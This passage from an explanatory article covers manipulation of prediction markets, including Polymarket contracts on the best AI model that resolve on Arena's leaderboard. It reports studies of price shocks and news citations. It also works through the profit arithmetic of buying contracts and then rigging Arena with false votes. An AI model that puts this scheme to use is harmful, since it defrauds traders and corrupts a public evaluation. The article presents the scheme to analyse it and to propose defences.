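| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

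Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the researchers could not assign these features at random. But all four differences are in the same direction, and they help explain why the Manifold results differ from the older ones. A presidential market a few weeks before an election has many people watching it and polls to compare it with, whereas the average Manifold market in the experiment had attracted 27 traders.

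It is harder to tell whether these findings apply where people trade serious money. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by four points in each of 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Prices again partly reversed, but a gap remained on all six days with complete data, so replacing charity with cash seems to have made little difference. The sums were still tiny, with an average trade costing $15.72, while the typical five-point move on Polymarket involves more than a thousand times as much.

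It's unclear whether price shocks would last longer in larger markets. Large markets attract professionals who look for mistakes, but Rasooly and Rozzi conjecture that a shock might last longer in a very valuable market, because it would cost more to undo and because other traders might assume that anyone spending so much must know something. They did not test this. The Intrade case gives the conjecture some support, while the quick recoveries at TradeSports count against it. The Manifold experiment suggests that small, plausible-looking moves can survive in quiet markets, but it gives no estimate for busy ones.

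*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which artificial bettors trade alongside a "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest and a mistaken view. Doubling either the whale's share of the market's money or the size of its mistake doubles the distortion in the price. The price recovers slowly if other bettors follow it or are slow to learn. These bettors receive new but imperfect evidence of the truth at every step, which makes the simulated market easier to correct than one about a product that is still secret.

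Exchanges have also become more open to very large traders. Smart and colleagues note that PredictIt, an American site, limited each person to $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced before the 2024 election that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. A low limit makes manipulation harder, but it also restricts the informed traders who would correct a manipulated price.

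### When the news repeats a price

A false price brings little publicity unless someone repeats it. Ibrahim and Zaki linked 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. They found 1,582 sentences quoting market odds and matched 918 of them to a particular market. They also found 44,976 sudden price moves of at least five points with unusually heavy buying or selling on one side.

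Some subjects are always in the news, so the study compared each market with itself. In the three days after a sharp move, journalists writing about a market's subject cited its odds about 33% more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. But citations were rare, and only about 1.4% of the moves in the cost analysis were followed by one within a week.

The best predictor of whether journalists cited a market was how much people had already traded in it, which the researchers used as a measure of prominence. They had expected the size of the move to matter most. The standardised coefficient was 0.610 for prominence and 0.159 for the size of the move. An increase of one standard deviation in prominence was associated with about 84% higher odds of citation, compared with about 17% for the size of the move.

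Prominent markets are also more expensive to move. Ibrahim and Zaki combined cost and citation rate by dividing the money that usually accompanied a five-point move by the share of moves cited within seven days.

| Markets | Money behind a five-point move (median) | Moves cited | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |
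| All politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| All technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.2 million |

The result stayed between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million across all five levels of prominence. An obscure market costs less to move, but its chance of being quoted is lower by about the same factor, so someone seeking publicity gains little by choosing one.

Many of the citations would have appeared without the price move, so the last column does not show what news coverage costs. If the 33% increase applied to these figures and the moves caused all of it, about three-quarters of the citations would have happened anyway, and each extra one would involve roughly $3 million to $4 million. Not all of that money is lost, because a trader who buys contracts to raise a price can sell them later, as the 2004 attack illustrates. The calculation covers only the 43% of contracts in which trading had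 a measurable effect on price.

None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated a market. The method detects concentrated trading, and honest traders who have just heard important news also trade heavily on one side. The findings also don't show that prices cause coverage, because a debate or a court ruling can move a price and attract heavy coverage in the same week. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the association held when they compared markets with others on the same topic in the same week, and also, at 27%, when they ignored citations on the day of the move. But neither check accounts for news, such as a court ruling, that affects one candidate more than others. To isolate the effect of the price, researchers would need a case where the number editors see changes but the news doesn't, such as a display fault.

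In technology markets, even the association did not replicate. Citations were about 27% more frequent after sharp moves in 2024 but about 9% less frequent in 2025. The researchers suggest that these markets often follow product announcements, which reporters cover directly. That sounds right for AI, since a journalist can write about a newly released model and has little need to cite the odds that it would be good.

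A price might still influence people who act on what they think others believe. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that a public probability gives people something to coordinate around, whether or not it is accurate. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, and party donors could see that others saw the same number. The effect should be strongest when a move lasts, many kinds of trader take part and other exchanges show similar odds. Donald Trump's odds of winning rose by 11 points after that debate, but only 2 points of that gain remained four hours later, which would give people little to coordinate around.

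Nechepurenko uses trading data to predict how much social force several price moves should have had, but this prediction does not measure what donors did. For AI, the argument is most plausible where people want to choose what others will choose. For example, a firm that builds tools for one company's models benefits if many customers use those models, so it may care about who is expected to lead as well as who leads now.

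### What a contract on the best AI model pays for

Polymarket uses Arena's ranking to resolve its monthly question about which company has the best AI model. A trader who is certain that Claude writes better software than Gemini may still bet on Google if Arena's voters are likely to put a Google model first. A headline such as "markets favour Google in AI" would present that forecast about one leaderboard as a judgment of the whole field.

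A contract's wording can decide who gets paid. Arena publishes several boards, and its style correction can change the order on them, as it did for Llama 4. A contract therefore has to specify which board counts, whether the style correction applies and when someone will check the page. It also needs a rule for ties, since scores appear as whole numbers and leads of a single point occur. If the rule broke ties alphabetically, Google would beat OpenAI with an equal score, so the price of Google's contract should be slightly higher, for a reason that a reader who sees only the percentage could not know.

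Because the contract is about companies, the number of strong models each company has also matters. Google held the top two places on the text board in November 2026, so votes that swapped those two models would have changed the leaderboard but not which company's contract paid.

Because the contract resolves on Arena's rankings, traders can check its price against an outside number, much as they could with Metaculus for some Manifold questions. This should protect the contract best near the end of the month. If one company leads by 20 points the day before settlement and no launch is expected, anyone buying to keep its rivals' price at 40% can expect to lose money. The price is probably easier to distort a month or more ahead, when the answer depends on unreleased models whose quality few people know.

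Trading volume in individual contracts has ranged from thousands of dollars to millions. In the smallest, a few hundred dollars might change the displayed odds, but hardly anyone would see them. Moving the odds five points took about $8,000 in the median technology contract with a measurable response. A large developer could easily afford that, but an advertisement would reach more people and carry no risk of a story about rigged odds.

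### Moving the price, the leaderboard or the money

Some traders buy contracts on a company to make it look stronger to an audience. Others buy contracts and then cast false votes on Arena to make them pay out, which changes the event that the market is supposed to predict. The trading can look the same in both cases, but the first kind of trader wants the price move to be seen, while the second should buy as quietly as possible, before the price reflects the plan.

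The second scheme has a calculable return:

expected profit = chance of success × number of contracts − amount paid for them − cost of the attack

Suppose a trader could buy 200,000 contracts on a company at 30 cents each without raising the price. They would cost $60,000 and pay $200,000 if the company came first. Suppose also that moving the company's model from second to first cost $99,000, the estimate for a Chatbot Arena that ignored votes on repeated questions. The trader would then need about an 80% chance of success to break even. If the only expense besides the contracts were the $440 program for recognising models, a chance slightly above 30% would be enough. Profits from a market in which a few thousand dollars change hands could not cover the $99,000 attack. Profits from a market with millions might, so Arena has to defend against more expensive attacks as these markets grow.

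Large bets also raise the financial stakes of Arena's decisions about which votes to discard and when to recalculate scores. If two companies were a point apart on the last day of the month, an ordinary correction could determine which traders get paid. Arena could reduce suspicion by forbidding its staff to trade these contracts and by announcing the dates of planned recalculations. The exchange could settle contracts using average scores over several days, which would make a brief burst of false votes less useful.

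Trading on inside knowledge tends to make the price more accurate. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's private Arena score, and knows that the model would take first place and will launch before the end of the month, could buy the company's contracts at 25 cents with little risk. The price would rise, and outsiders watching it might learn of the launch early. But the people on the other side of those trades would lose money, and if they came to expect this, they would stop trading or demand better prices. An executive who can choose the launch date has a further advantage, because launching two days earlier could turn a losing contract into a winning one.

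American commodities law prohibits both manipulating the price of a contract and trading on information obtained in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to keep test results secret. It does not prohibit trading on a sincere but mistaken belief, though a fan who overrates a company may push up the price of its contract as far as a manipulator would. Regulators would have to prove that a trader was manipulating the price and not just mistaken.

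Trading records are of limited help in identifying manipulation. Polymarket's trades are public, but the traders' names are not. Losses do not prove manipulation, as the ambiguity over the Intrade account shows, and profits do not rule it out. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and profited when Trump won, but according to Smart and colleagues the bet had also temporarily raised Trump's odds. Informed trades should have lasting effects on prices, but random trades on Manifold did too, so a price that doesn't fall back may still have been manipulated.

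There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone trading an AI contract to make a developer look stronger. Strong evidence would be a series of purchases at poor prices, timed for a launch or a funding round and traced to someone who benefited from the attention. An exchange that knows its customers' identities could look for this pattern, but outsiders mostly cannot, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A better reason to doubt that it happens often is that journalists rarely quote technology odds, so the trades would have brought little publicity.

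Suspicion of manipulation can make market prices less useful even when no one is manipulating them. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, managers used market prices to help them choose policies. When they merely suspected that manipulators were present, they trusted the prices less and made worse choices. Details about a market can help readers judge its odds on AI. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists who quote odds also report the exchange, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume, much as they would give a poll's dates and sample size. Readers of odds on the best AI model would then learn from the contract's wording that the odds are about Arena.
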